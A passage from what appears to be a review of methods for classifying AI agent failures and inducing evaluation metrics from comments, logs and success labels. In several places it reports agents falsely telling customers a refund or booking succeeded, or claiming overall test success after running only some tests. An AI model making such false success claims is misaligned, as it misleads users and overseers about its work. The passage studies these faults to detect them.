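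Roig's notes are much more detailed than the four patterns. For example, when DeepSeek V3.1 failed a spreadsheet task, it sometimes guessed the values in a column, sometimes treated every order that wasn't "active" as "inactive", and sometimes counted the Northeast as part of the East. Roig traces all three mistakes to the model not looking at enough of the data. One broad pattern covers them well because a habit of looking at more of the data would prevent all three.

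The four broad patterns also lose information in other cases. In three runs, DeepSeek copied the right lines from a file but removed the full stops, which doesn't clearly fit any of the patterns. The "too helpful" pattern is also too broad to identify a specific fix. On one set of database questions, DeepSeek succeeded in 53% of runs. When it was also told to inspect the database first and answer 0 if a company was missing, it succeeded in 87.5%. Most of the remaining failures involved missing order statuses, which the added instruction didn't cover.

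Other lists are longer than Roig's four patterns and shorter than Li and colleagues' 65 types. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (Madvil, Dym and colleagues, 2026) describes AgentRx, which sorts 115 failed runs into nine categories. In *Diagnosing with Insights*, Bi, Gao and colleagues (2026) combined their own reading of failed runs with earlier lists to produce ten categories.

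| Taxonomy | Material | Broadest level | Most specific level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roig | 900 runs | 4 patterns | Informal notes for each task |
| AgentRx | 115 failed runs | 9 categories | 9 categories |
| Bi and colleagues | Failed runs and earlier lists | 3 dimensions | 10 modes |
| MAST | 200 multi-agent runs | 3 categories | 14 modes |
| TRAIL | 148 runs, labelled by step | 3 categories | 20 labels |
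| Li and colleagues | 1,593 failure records | 3 branches | 65 types |

Most of these taxonomies have three or four top-level groups. They differ mainly in how finely they divide those groups, which depends a lot on what the labels are for. Li and colleagues wanted to send each failure to whoever could repair it, so a broken service and a badly formed request needed separate labels. Bi and colleagues turned every failure mode into an automatic check with its own instructions for a language model, so each extra mode meant another check to write and test. Roig was looking for general lessons about deploying agents, and a list of 65 labels would not have taught them well.

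The failure types also depend on the material being read. Li and colleagues compared their types with MAST and found that 63% of the GitHub failures belonged to types with no MAST counterpart. When they inspected 50 failures individually, they judged that MAST could not express 39 of them. Bug reports contain many broken tools and services, while conversations between agents contain many misunderstandings, which MAST divides more finely.

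Taxonomies with a similar number of broad groups can still classify the same error differently. In one TRAIL trace, an agent said it would pass a task to its search agent, but the code it wrote only printed the task. The annotators labelled this as choosing the wrong tool, which TRAIL counts as a reasoning error. In Bi and colleagues' taxonomy, it fits "action mismatch", an action error. The closest mode in MAST is acting against stated reasoning, which comes under misalignment between agents. The same line of code could therefore make an agent appear to have a reasoning problem in one report and a coordination problem in another.

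### Criteria that change during grading

A single person's criteria can also change as they grade. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) calls this problem criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading helps them work out what their criteria are. The team observed this in a qualitative study of EvalGen, a tool that suggests criteria and turns each one into candidate code or prompts for an LLM judge. Users grade a sample of outputs, and the tool selects the candidates that best match their grades. Some of the users' criteria seemed to depend on which outputs they had seen.

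The study concerned LLM outputs in general, but long trajectories give people even more chances to change their minds about what to count. Suppose an annotator is counting false claims of success, and at first she includes only false statements about bookings. In run 51, the agent says that a refund "should arrive soon" after the payment system has rejected it, and she decides to count this too. If she finds 6 false claims in the first 50 runs and 14 in the next 50, the increase may be due only to her broader definition. She has to reread the first 50 runs with that definition to find out.

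The later definition may well be better, so drift isn't simply carelessness. But it means that nobody can write a complete rubric before looking at any runs, and that labels from the learning phase shouldn't go straight into the final count. One remedy is to go back over old records after each change, as Li and colleagues do. Another is to freeze the definitions and then label held-out runs.

### What the work costs and what it buys

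The main burden of hand-labelling is the expert time it takes. Labelling and checking a TRAIL trace took nearly two hours, so the whole dataset needed roughly 275 hours. Annotators received $12.66 per trace, or under $1,900 in total, but this excludes the time of the researchers who did the checking. At nearly two hours each, the 21,730 runs that Kapoor and colleagues collected would take about 40,000 hours to label, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person. Hand-labelling is therefore practical for writing definitions and testing them on a sample, but seldom for scoring every run.

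A fixed list of labels also becomes outdated. The agents in TRAIL ran on o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which are now well out of date. Newer models may make fewer formatting errors and more mistakes that no one had seen in 2025. Annotators who have only the old labels will tend to give a new fault the closest label, even if it fits poorly. The list also reflects the assumptions of whoever wrote it, since someone who expects agents to fail at reasoning may never create a label for a broken payment service.

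A written definition keeps its meaning from one study to the next. A company can apply the same definition of a false claim to two versions of its agent to see whether false claims became rarer. Outsiders can read the definition, look at the runs and dispute a label. They can also compare two taxonomies type by type, as Li and colleagues did with MAST, which would be impossible if analysts had kept only private notes.

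Adding a label to the list or broadening an existing one makes old and new counts incomparable until someone relabels the old runs. That was manageable for Li and colleagues' 1,593 short records but would take a great deal of work for thousands of long trajectories. An easier compromise is to leave the existing definitions alone and add an "other" label with a space for notes. If its share grows, the analysts know that the list is out of date and can use the notes to write new codes.

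## How can metrics be induced from people's comments on agent runs?

Metric induction means deriving metrics from data instead of fixing them beforehand, and one possible source is people's comments on agent runs. Experts took nearly two hours to label a single TRAIL trace, but someone who has just watched an agent work can usually say in a sentence or two what it did well or badly. *AutoLibra* (Zhu, Cuvin et al., 2026) describes a method in which language models code and group such comments, as a human analyst does in thematic analysis. The method then checks the resulting metrics against the comments.

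### Collecting the comments

Zhu and colleagues used runs from four main sources. In CoGym (Collaborative Gym), a person and an agent work together on a travel plan, a data analysis or the related-work section of a research paper. In Sotopia, agents talk to each other in social situations. WebArena and WebVoyager test agents on websites.

The CoGym comments came from the people who had worked with the agent and covered 197 runs. For the other sources, five of the paper's six authors wrote the comments, covering 100 runs per source. They read the task and then every observation and action as text, and wrote one comment about the whole run. Their instructions were to name particular good or bad behaviours and to avoid general remarks such as "The agent is good at solving the task". Each comment took less than five minutes, so 100 runs took about eight hours at most. The team held out a random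 20% of the runs.

### From a comment to a metric

One comment often makes several points. GPT-4o reads the comment together with the trajectory, separates the points and finds the part of the run that each one refers to. The result is a list of aspects, each with three parts:

aspect = (behaviour, feedback, sign)

One CoGym user praised the agent for a consistent holiday itinerary but complained that it froze in the last couple of minutes. That comment contains two aspects:

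| Behaviour | Feedback | Sign |
|---|---|---|
| Creates a 20-day itinerary for the Maldives | The itinerary is consistent | Positive |
| Stops responding near the end | The agent froze | Negative |

On most datasets, a comment yields between one and five aspects, with an average between one and two.

Another model, o3-mini, then receives the aspects from all the runs at once and groups them into N metrics. It is prompted to group only very similar behaviours, but not to tie a metric to one website or one character. Each metric has a definition and lists of good and bad behaviours. The same metric can cover both praise and complaints. For example, the complaint about freezing is grouped with another user's remark that the agent was quick to write and run a Python script, because both concern how promptly the agent responds.

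In one web task, the agent had to compare the iPhone 14 Pro with the iPhone 15 Pro but selected the iPhone 16 Pro Max. The commenter pointed out that the agent hadn't used the drop-down menu to choose the right models. This aspect became part of a metric called "Element Interaction Accuracy", which covers whether the agent uses the correct links, buttons and text boxes. One of the metric's examples of good behaviour is an agent using a search bar to look for news about Brexit.

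Zhu and colleagues first tried k-means, a standard method for grouping similar items, on numerical representations of the aspects. This mostly grouped the aspects by task instead of by behaviour. A metric for "comments about phone shopping" would be of little use to a developer, since it could combine bad searches, wrong clicks and misread prices.

### Scoring runs and checking the metrics

An LLM judge, again o3-mini, rates each run on each metric as +1, −1 or not applicable. A metric about search terms, for example, doesn't apply to a task without a search. The score for a metric leaves out the runs where it doesn't apply:

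metric score = runs rated +1 / (runs rated +1 + runs rated −1)

If the judge rates 30 runs +1, 10 runs −1 and 60 runs as not applicable, the score is 75%, based only on the 40 runs rated +1 or −1. The score also depends on how the judge treats doubtful cases. Moving five of the −1 ratings to "not applicable" would raise it to 86% without any change in the agent.

Zhu and colleagues call each +1 or −1 rating a trait of the run. To check the metrics, GPT-4o compares the traits of each run with the aspects of its comment. It matches positive aspects only with positive traits, and negative aspects only with negative ones. For every aspect, it picks the best-matching trait or decides that there is none. Two "meta-metrics" then summarise the matches over the whole dataset:

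coverage = aspects with a matching trait / all aspects

redundancy = traits with no matching aspect / all traits

In one WebVoyager run, the task was to find and save a recipe with chicken and quinoa, and the agent saved "Slow Cooked Chicken Stew". The commenter made two points: the agent found a recipe efficiently, and the recipe contained no chicken breast or quinoa. The judge detected four traits.

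| Trait | Rating | Matching point in the comment |
|---|---|---|
| The search query was correct | +1 | None |
| The agent used the correct buttons | +1 | None |
| The agent should have chosen a different recipe | −1 | None |
| The recipe lacks quinoa | −1 | No chicken breast or quinoa |

One of the two aspects has a match, so coverage is 50%. Three of the four traits have no match, so redundancy is 75%.

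The remark about efficiency has no match because the judge marked the efficiency metric as not applicable. Low coverage can therefore mean either that a metric is missing or that the judge didn't apply an existing one as the commenter would have.

The word "redundancy" is also misleading here. The traits about the query and the buttons add information that the commenter left out. Only the trait about choosing a different recipe is redundant in the ordinary sense, since it largely repeats the complaint about quinoa.

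### How many metrics to keep

Zhu and colleagues choose N from the data. They generate 20 candidate sets of 4 to 13 metrics each and calculate the coverage and redundancy of every set. They discard any set whose coverage is more than one percentage point below the highest, then choose the least redundant of the rest. They repeat the search with N within two of the chosen set's size until coverage and redundancy settle, which usually takes at most three rounds.

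Suppose the first round includes these four sets (the figures are hypothetical):

| N | Coverage | Redundancy | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80% | 52% | Discarded, because its coverage is too low |
| 7 | 87.5% | 60% | Chosen |
| 9 | 88% | 66% | Close enough on coverage, but more redundant |
| 12 | 88% | 71% | Close enough on coverage, but more redundant |

The next round would search from N = 5 to N = 9. The rule gives coverage almost absolute priority, so the five-metric set would lose even if its redundancy were only 20%. The margin of one percentage point is also small. Eighty runs with one or two aspects each yield 80 to 160 aspects, so the margin is about one aspect, and a single doubtful match can decide whether a set stays in the search. Zhu and colleagues also tried more elaborate searches, including genetic algorithms, but none gave better results.

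The best coverage levelled off at about six to ten metrics, depending on the dataset, while redundancy kept rising as N grew. Coverage probably levelled off because a few metrics are enough for the behaviours people mention often. Further metrics mostly split the existing ones. The uncovered aspects may be too unusual to get their own metric, or they may be points on which the judge and the commenter disagree, which adding metrics would not resolve.

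Redundancy rises because every extra metric produces more ratings, while the comments stay the same length. Each aspect can match at most one trait, which sets a minimum:

redundancy ≥ 1 − (number of aspects / number of traits)

If comments mention 1.5 aspects on average and the judge finds six traits per run, redundancy is at least 75%, even if every metric is well defined and every rating is correct. With three traits per run, the minimum is 50%. A redundancy of 60% therefore doesn't mean that 60% of the metrics are useless.

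### Results by dataset

Coverage reached 88% on both WebArena and WebVoyager but only 60% on Sotopia, with CoGym in between. Zhu and colleagues suggest that Sotopia's tasks are too diverse for a small set of metrics. Disagreement may also lower Sotopia's coverage, because it is easier to tell whether an agent clicked the right button than whether it negotiated well. Coverage was slightly lower on held-out comments (see the section on overfitting).

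When Zhu and colleagues removed the lists of good and bad behaviours and kept only the definitions, coverage fell by up to 30%, with the largest drop on CoGym. An example can show whether a two-minute silence during a long calculation counts as a failure, which a definition such as "responds promptly" leaves open.

The team also tested the method on two text games, in an experiment on improving agents that a later section covers. In Baba-Is-AI, the player changes the rules by pushing blocks with words on them. For example, moving a block out of "wall is stop" lets the player walk through walls. In MiniHack, the player explores mazes, fights monsters and pushes boulders. After each change to the agent, people commented on new runs. The model that groups the aspects then kept the existing definitions, added new examples to them and created new metrics where necessary.

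| Meta-metric | Round 0 | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baba-Is-AI: coverage | 65% | 83% | 85% | 92% |
| Baba-Is-AI: redundancy | 58% | 59% | 47% | 59% |
| MiniHack: coverage | 83% | 82% | 88% | No round 3 |
| MiniHack: redundancy | 61% | 66% | 71% | No round 3 |

Each round used few commented runs (18 for Baba-Is-AI), so small changes between rounds mean little. In MiniHack, the set grew from six metrics to nine and redundancy rose each time, as expected from the minimum above.

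Keeping the old definitions is meant to make scores comparable between rounds, but adding examples may make them less comparable. If removing examples changes the judge's ratings enough to lower coverage by up to 30%, adding them could change the ratings too. The judge would then have to rate the old runs again, as with hand-written labels.

### Are the induced metrics fine-grained?

Induced metrics can be fine-grained or coarse. In Baba-Is-AI, "Interaction with Immovable Obstacles" mainly concerns whether the agent keeps pushing things that can't move. "Context-Sensitive Decision Making" is much broader. Its bad behaviours include exploring without purpose, walking into walls repeatedly and changing irrelevant rules, which may need different fixes. An agent can also avoid one of these behaviours and show another in the same run, but the judge has to give a single rating.

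Neither coverage nor redundancy measures how detailed the metrics are. Suppose there are 100 runs, each with one aspect in its comments, and a single metric, "handled the task competently". If the judge agrees with the commenter's praise or criticism in 90 runs, and the matching model accepts such a vague match, coverage is 90% and redundancy is 10%. That redundancy is far lower than any Zhu and colleagues report for the games, where only one of their sets has higher coverage. Yet a reader would learn little more from this metric than from a success rate.

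This outcome is less likely because the search starts at four metrics and the prompt asks for groups of very similar behaviours. The level of detail therefore depends heavily on how well a language model follows one instruction. A developer still has to read the definitions to see whether they are specific enough to act on.

### Human checks of each step

People reviewed samples of the models' work at three of the four steps. For each step and dataset, they marked each of 40 instances as completely correct or not. The table shows the share they marked completely correct.

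| Step | CoGym | Sotopia | WebArena | WebVoyager | Baba-Is-AI | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Splitting comments into aspects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| Rating runs | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Matching traits with aspects | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.95 | 0.90 |

These averages are high, but they are acceptance rates, not values of Cohen's kappa, and the reviewers checked answers instead of producing their own. Errors can also build up across steps. If they were independent, about 79% of cases (0.95 × 0.92 × 0.90) would get through all three steps without an error.

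Matching was least reliable on WebArena and WebVoyager, the two datasets with the highest coverage. On WebVoyager, the reviewers accepted 33 of 40 instances. The published rates don't separate false matches, which raise coverage, from missed matches, which lower it, so the 88% coverage figure could be too high or too low by several points.

Nobody directly checked the grouping of aspects into metrics, because Zhu and colleagues considered it too time-consuming for a reviewer to sort more than 400 aspects. They argue that coverage and redundancy validate the grouping indirectly, since badly formed metrics would match the comments poorly. These measures can expose metrics that miss the point of the comments, but they are less likely to expose metrics that are too broad or combine unrelated faults, because these can still match many comments. A quicker direct check would be to show reviewers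 pairs of aspects from the same metric and ask whether both describe the same behaviour.

The checks also apply only to the older models that the team used, GPT-4o and o3-mini. *AutoLibra*'s metrics are written in plain language, so a newer judge model can use them, but it may apply them differently. *AutoMetrics* (2025), a study of automatically generated metrics that approximate human judgments, found that metrics made with one model performed worse when another model ran them. It recommends optimising the metrics again when a better model comes out, instead of just switching models.

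### Real behaviour that nobody mentioned

A person who has less than five minutes and writes only one comment will leave things out. If the judge correctly detects that an agent repeated a search four times, but the commenter mentioned only the wrong answer, that detection raises redundancy.

The checks suggest this happens often. In the last round of Baba-Is-AI, 59 of every 100 traits had no matching aspect, while reviewers accepted 90% of the judge's ratings for that game. Even if all 10 wrong ratings in every 100 were for unmatched traits, 49 of the 59 would still be correct. This estimate is rough because the reviewers checked only a sample and some of the correct traits may repeat each other. Still, redundancy seems to depend more on how little people write than on how often the judge is wrong.

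Longer runs make the problem worse. In *SearchAuditor* (2026), a study of agents that search for information, failed runs averaged 73 messages and 65,000 tokens. That is roughly 49,000 English words, which would take more than three hours to read. The annotators therefore started from passages that Claude Opus 4.6 had flagged as possible errors, which they could correct or reject. The same help would let commenters cover more of a long run, but their comments would then partly depend on which passages the model flagged.

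One person's comment may not give a complete account of a run, because careful readers of the same run can focus on different things. For *LongRCA Bench* (2026), graduate students in computer science looked for the step at which a failed run first went wrong. In 310 pairs of independent readings, the two readers chose the same step 40% of the time and steps more than 20 apart 38% of the time. Finding a root cause is a different task from writing an open comment, though, and two readers could notice the same faults but disagree about which one was decisive.

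Collecting several comments per run would help. Suppose a run contains six behaviours worth noting, the judge detects all six, and two commenters each mention a different two. Redundancy is 67% when measured against either comment alone but 33% when measured against both, even though the metrics and ratings are the same. Zhu and colleagues leave collecting multiple comments per run to future work.

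Another option is to show people the judge's findings and ask whether they are right. *Counsel* (2026) evaluates LLM judges this way. A judge critiques an agent's step and decides whether the step contains an error, and people then annotate the judge's output. For *AutoLibra*, reviewers could sort the unmatched traits into correct, incorrect and repeated ones, and only the last two groups would count against the metrics. This takes more human time than writing a short comment and can't reveal faults that the judge missed, so it would supplement open comments but not replace them.

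### Faults that people don't notice

Coverage measures how well the metrics reproduce what people said, which can differ from what went wrong. If an agent falsely announces a refund, the customer might comment, "It sorted out my refund quickly." A judge that finds no refund in the log and gives a rating of −1 can't match that positive comment. The comment counts as uncovered and the judge's correct finding counts as redundant, so both meta-metrics get worse because the judge detected a fault that the customer couldn't see. Many of the corrupt successes described earlier involve this kind of hidden fault.

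Coverage also weights every remark equally. If one commenter in 80 reports that the agent charged the wrong credit card, that remark may make up less than 1% of all the aspects. The selection rule allows a loss of up to one percentage point of coverage in return for lower redundancy, so it could replace a set that includes a metric for wrong charges with a set that doesn't. A company that uses the method should add its own metrics for rare but serious faults, whether or not anyone has commented on them.

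### Who wrote the comments

Outside CoGym, the people who commented on the runs also designed the method. They knew that a language model would turn their comments into metrics, and may have written more clearly and specifically than ordinary users would. In the paper's 2025 preprint, Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how a commenter's experience affects the metrics and that their commenters were experts in AI agents. They also warn that the metrics could reflect the biases of the language models that extract them.

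CoGym is a better test of how the method works with ordinary comments. *Collaborative Gym* (Shao, Samuel and colleagues, 2024) recruited 99 people with relevant expertise or a practical need for the work. It reports 150 runs, though Zhu and colleagues count 197 with comments. These users had to wait for the agent, answer its questions and use its interface. The metrics induced from their comments include "Responsiveness and Efficiency" and "Interface and User Experience", which someone reading a log afterwards would be less likely to think of.

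Users also care about different things in different tasks. In Shao and colleagues' study, participants rated their satisfaction with the collaboration at an average of 4.06 out of 5 for data analysis, where they mostly asked questions and left the coding to the agent. The average was 3.06 for related-work sections, because users often knew the field, had strong views on how to organise the papers and had to direct the agent step by step. Comments from the data analysis users alone might produce few metrics for how well an agent follows step-by-step directions.

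Zhu and colleagues collected only one comment per run, so they couldn't compare the metrics that experts and ordinary users would produce from the same runs. A useful study of a web agent would have customers and developers comment separately on the same 100 runs, induce a set of metrics from each group's comments, and measure how well each set covers the other group's comments.

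## How can metrics be induced from trajectories or outcomes, without written comments?

Most agent runs leave a log but no written comment. Some also have a success label from a benchmark's check or a simple rating such as a thumbs up. Metric induction can start from any of these, and the choice affects which behaviours the metrics cover. Logs record what the agent did but not which parts mattered. Labels and ratings indicate how well each run went, without the reasons.

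### AdaMAST: failure codes from unlabelled runs

Several members of the MAST team later built AdaMAST, which produces a separate failure taxonomy for each agent system (Cemri, Cojocaru and colleagues, 2026, *Fantastic Adaptive Taxonomies and How to Use Them*). Nobody writes the failure codes or labels the runs by hand. The team defined only three broad axes in advance, based on where a developer would make the repair.

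| Axis | What needs repair | Example of an induced code |
|---|---|---|
| System | The software around the agents | The final answer breaks the required format |
| Role | One agent's part in the team | The coordinator merges conflicting answers |
| Domain | Knowledge of the task | The solution violates a physical law |

AdaMAST builds the taxonomy in four phases:

1. **Analysis.** A language model reads a sample of runs and describes the domain, its common errors and the role of each agent. A simple program also searches the logs for signs of trouble, such as loops, refusals, tool errors and text that breaks off.
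2. **Curation.** The model proposes candidate codes for each axis separately. For the system and domain axes, it first suggests likely failures from general knowledge, then keeps those that the runs support. Role codes come only from the runs, so a system without distinct roles may get none.
3. **Consolidation.** The model merges duplicates, moves misplaced codes, rejects unsupported ones and looks for gaps.
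4. **Agreement.** Four LLM annotators apply the draft to held-out runs, and AdaMAST accepts it only if they agree closely enough.

The first three phases take at least 17 model calls in a standard run. In 203 taxonomies that Cemri and colleagues examined, the median number of codes fell from 24 to 20 between the first proposals and the end of consolidation. Fifteen of the taxonomies grew, because the last check can add codes as well as remove them.

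In AdaMAST's agreement phase, the annotators label five runs per round. They look for errors independently, keep those that at least two of them found, assign each error to an axis and then to a code, and discuss disagreements about the codes. The taxonomy passes if their average pairwise kappa is at least 0.75 and coverage is at least 0.70. Coverage is measured on the errors that the models found, not on points raised by people. If the taxonomy fails, AdaMAST merges, adds or relabels codes and tries again, for up to five rounds.

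Cemri and colleagues state that this agreement check measures whether annotators are consistent, not whether they are correct. For example, if an agent announces a refund that it never made and all four annotators believe the announcement, they will agree perfectly and all be wrong.

The gate is also easier to pass than a kappa of 0.75 suggests. It measures agreement on broad areas of failure, so annotators who often confuse two codes on the same axis could still pass. The annotators also agree on a list of errors before sorting them, which removes disagreements about whether an error occurred.

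### Checking the codes against expert labels

To test correctness, Cemri and colleagues used 117 traces from TRAIL, the dataset in which four experts labelled errors by hand. AdaMAST induced 29 codes without using those labels. A panel of four language models then labelled the traces twice with the same prompts, once using TRAIL's 20 hand-made categories and once using the induced codes. The panel's agreement with the experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.516 with TRAIL's categories and 0.682 with the induced codes.

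This is good evidence that induced codes can help a judge recognise broad kinds of failure, but it covers only reasoning, planning and system errors. The induced list also had an advantage because it came from TRAIL's own traces, whereas the hand-made categories rest mainly on earlier research.

The result also depends on how the four models' labels are combined. The 0.682 figure comes from counting a category as present if at least one model flags it. Agreement falls quickly under stricter rules, unless the models also have to quote evidence and discuss their labels.

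| Models that must flag a category | Basic prompts | With quoted evidence and discussion |
|---|---|---|
| At least one | 0.682 | 0.761 |
| At least two | 0.500 | 0.725 |
| At least three | 0.307 | 0.645 |

All the figures in this table are for the induced codes. Cemri and colleagues compare these codes with the hand-made list only under the loosest rule and with basic prompts, so it is unclear whether evidence and discussion would also have improved the hand-made list's results.

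On TRAIL's 20 leaf labels, the panel's kappa with the experts was only about 0.34, while pairwise kappas among the four models ranged from 0.59 to 0.79. The models often shared a reading of the traces that differed from the experts', which an agreement gate can't detect. Some of the disagreement with the experts may come from translating the induced codes into TRAIL's labels. For example, six of the codes, including one for mixing up entities and one for using the wrong date, map to the single label for a misunderstood problem.

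AdaMAST induces codes that overlap little across domains, and agents can improve when given these codes as feedback. Later sections cover both findings.

### Coding in rounds, and clustering

AdaMAST drafts its codes from a sample and then revises them. *Using Grounded Theory for Agent Behavior Analysis at Scale* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes AutoTraceGT, which follows grounded theory more closely. One LLM agent reads a run and writes short codes, each with a quotation and the steps it refers to. A second agent groups the codes from a batch of 30 runs into categories. A third agent compares these categories with the existing list and decides whether to add, merge, split or flag each one. The process stops when additions make up less than 20% of the changes in two consecutive rounds, which is a looser rule than waiting until no new codes appear.

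Lu and colleagues compared the results with human failure taxonomies. AutoTraceGT recovered 75% of the human categories for simulated household tasks, 74% for research questions and 91% for online shopping. A single prompt containing as many runs as would fit recovered 60%, 55% and 64%, so reading the runs in rounds seems to help.

AutoTraceGT also produced 17 categories that had no match in the human lists. Two graduate students judged all 17 to be real behaviours, and both classed 14 of them as failures. One was an agent announcing a new plan and then carrying on as before. The students may have been more likely to accept a category because they saw excerpts and notes that the models had selected, but the human lists were clearly incomplete.

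A codebook made with GPT-5-mini cost between $0.74 and $1.91, far less than human coding. But Lu and colleagues warn that it can inherit the blind spots of the model that wrote it. They found similar categories with different models, so the categories are less likely to reflect the quirks of a single model, though the models could still share errors.

Even if reading one run is cheap, reading all of them is expensive for a company with millions of steps to analyse. *Taxi* (Dar, 2026) describes a system that converts the text of every step into numbers and groups similar steps using k-means. A language model names each cluster after reading a small sample of its steps. The system assigns new steps to the nearest existing cluster.

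Runs with similar text can differ in behaviour, though. "Your refund has been issued" can be true in one run and false in another, depending on an earlier tool result, but both messages would probably be put in the same cluster. Dar also notes that long blocks of code can obscure the behaviour of interest, and that old clusters may fit new runs poorly. *AutoLibra* had a related problem when k-means grouped its aspects mostly by task.

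*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) clusters runs using descriptions written by a language model. Each description is in general terms and covers aspects of the run such as planning and verification. This should reduce the influence of task-specific wording, but it requires a model to read every run.

### Finding out which behaviours go with failure

A taxonomy induced from logs alone doesn't show which codes matter most. Cemri and colleagues applied one to 150 bug-fixing sessions, 34% of which failed. In 61 sessions, the agent ran only some of the tests but reported overall success, and 41% of those sessions failed. In 12 sessions, the agent changed files unrelated to the bug, and 11 of those sessions failed. Ranking codes by frequency would put the first problem well above the second, even though the second is a much stronger sign of failure. However, 12 sessions is a small sample.

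*Gym-Anything* (2026) makes the same kind of comparison for agents that operate desktop software, using 701 passed and 2,280 failed runs. Failed logins, unreachable services and similar obstacles took up 23% of the steps in failed runs and 4% in passed ones. The agent saved or exported its work in 52% of passed runs and 33% of failed ones. The difference in saving is less informative than it looks, because saving usually comes last and a stuck agent never gets that far. Telling agents to save more often wouldn't necessarily make them succeed.

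Task difficulty is a more serious problem. In *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction*, Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues (2026) give an example with two bugs in Django, a Python web framework. One agent attempted each bug ten times, and succeeded nine times on the first bug and once on the second. Suppose a predictor ignores the runs and gives every attempt at the first bug a 10% risk of failure and every attempt at the second a 90% risk.

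A common measure of such predictors is AUROC, the chance that a random failed run gets a higher risk score than a random successful one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing. The 10 failures and 10 successes form 100 pairs. The predictor ranks 81 correctly and one wrongly, and the other 18 are ties:

AUROC = (81 + 18 × 0.5) / 100 = 0.90

Within either task, however, every attempt has the same score, so AUROC is 0.50. The score depends only on which bug is harder, not on how the agent behaved. Similarly, in one large set of runs, a predictor that used only each task's failure rate reached an AUROC of 0.945 overall and 0.50 within tasks.

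A metric induced from success labels can reflect the difficulty of the task rather than the quality of the agent's behaviour. For example, "The agent edits a database file" might predict failure only because database bugs are hard. A metric's relationship with success can even reverse depending on which runs are compared. *Beyond Resolution Rates* (2026) reports that each coding agent's failed runs were longer than its successful ones, by between 14% and 112%, but that when different agents were compared on the same task, the successful runs were longer.

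The best remedy is to compare successes and failures by the same agent at the same task. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026) does something similar when training a model to write rubrics. The model earns a reward when its rubric ranks successful attempts at a subtask above failed attempts at the same subtask, so recognising hard subtasks doesn't help. Such comparisons require repeated attempts with mixed results, which can be scarce. In the three main datasets that Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues analysed, only 22% to 28% of combinations of agent and task included both a success and a failure.

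### RubricForge: a rubric from success labels

Success labels can also guide the wording of a judge's rubric. *Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* (Quinn, Dylan and colleagues, 2026) describes RubricForge, a method for cases where the benchmark's check is available during development but not afterwards. For example, a company can't issue a real refund just to find out whether its agent handled a request correctly.

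The search starts from a generic hand-written rubric. A judge applies it to a few labelled runs, and a language model then receives the runs that the judge got wrong, together with their true labels. The model rewrites the rubric to describe visible evidence that would have led to the right verdict. After about 200 judging calls, RubricForge keeps the version that agrees best with the labels on a separate set of validation runs:

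agreement = runs where the verdict matches the label / all runs

Quinn and colleagues care most about a different quantity:

false-pass rate = failed runs that the judge passes / all failed runs

They argue that a false pass can put a broken agent into use, while a false fail only requires a retry. But the search maximises agreement, so it weights both errors equally.

The τ-bench experiment used 85 runs for the search, 26 for validation and 62 held-out runs for testing. The same small model, Qwen2.5-7B, served as both agent and judge. The table also includes a judge that marks every run as a failure.

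| Measure | Generic rubric | RubricForge | Fail every run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Successes recognised | 2 of 10 | 2 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Failures passed | 9 of 52 | 6 of 52 | 0 of 52 |
| False-pass rate | 0.173 | 0.115 | 0 |
| Agreement with labels | 73% | 77% | 84% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.026 | 0.092 | 0 |

Quinn and colleagues describe the new false-pass rate as about half the old one, but it is one third lower. They also report that the gain in overall agreement isn't statistically significant (p = 0.248). The two rubrics gave different verdicts on only three runs, and RubricForge was right each time. If the rubrics were equally good, three disagreements would all favour the same one about a quarter of the time (2 × 0.5³ = 0.25). The lower false-pass rate comes from the same three runs, so it is no more certain than the gain in agreement.

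Neither rubric produced a useful judge. With either one, the judge recognised only two of the ten successful runs, and its kappa was close to zero. The last column shows why a false-pass rate means little by itself, since a judge that rejects every run gets a perfect score. Qwen2.5-7B is now well out of date, so the experiment is weak evidence of how much a current model would gain from an induced rubric.

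Results were mixed on WebShop, where agents shop online and get partial credit for a close match. The induced rubric wrongly passed 22 of the 47 failed runs, down from 23. It ranked the runs slightly better, but its scores were further from the true ones.

The three runs that RubricForge caught do contain the kind of fault it is meant to find. In one, the booking tool returned an error because the payment amount didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. The generic judge passed the run with high confidence. RubricForge correctly failed it, but attributed the failure mainly to the criterion on authenticating the user, so a developer who trusted that explanation would have started by checking the login.

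The final rubric has five criteria: authentication, verifying the order, fulfilling the request, using tools without errors, and communicating clearly. Quinn and colleagues removed each criterion in turn. Removing the one on fulfilling the request raised false passes from six to seven, and removing the one on tool errors lowered them to five. Removing any of the other three changed nothing.

These differences are tiny, but the pattern makes sense. Whether the agent fulfilled the request is the most useful criterion for predicting a success label because it is almost the definition of success. A search that rewards only correct verdicts does not favour narrow criteria over broad ones, so it may produce a better-worded coarse metric instead of a fine-grained one.

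### AutoMetrics: weights from sparse ratings

Many products collect thumbs up and thumbs down, or ratings from 1 to 5, without asking for a reason. *AutoMetrics* uses such ratings to choose and weight a set of metrics. By default, a language model first generates 17 candidate metrics for the task, mostly criteria or rubrics for an LLM judge. The method then uses written descriptions of these and a bank of 48 existing metrics to pick the 30 that best suit the task.

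Next, it scores the rated outputs with all 30 and compares the scores with the ratings. It uses partial least squares, a form of regression that can cope with many overlapping metrics and few ratings. If X contains the standardised metric scores and y the ratings, the method chooses the weights w that maximise:

cov(Xw, y)², where w has length 1

In this simple version, each metric's weight is proportional to its own correlation with the ratings. Suppose three metrics have correlations of 0.6, 0.3 and −0.2. Dividing each by √(0.36 + 0.09 + 0.04) = 0.7 gives weights of 0.86, 0.43 and −0.29. *AutoMetrics* keeps the five metrics with the largest absolute weights and refits the model. It then drops any generated metric with a negative weight, because generated metrics are supposed to measure good qualities. With this weighting, two nearly identical metrics can both get a high weight, so the total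 counts the same quality twice.

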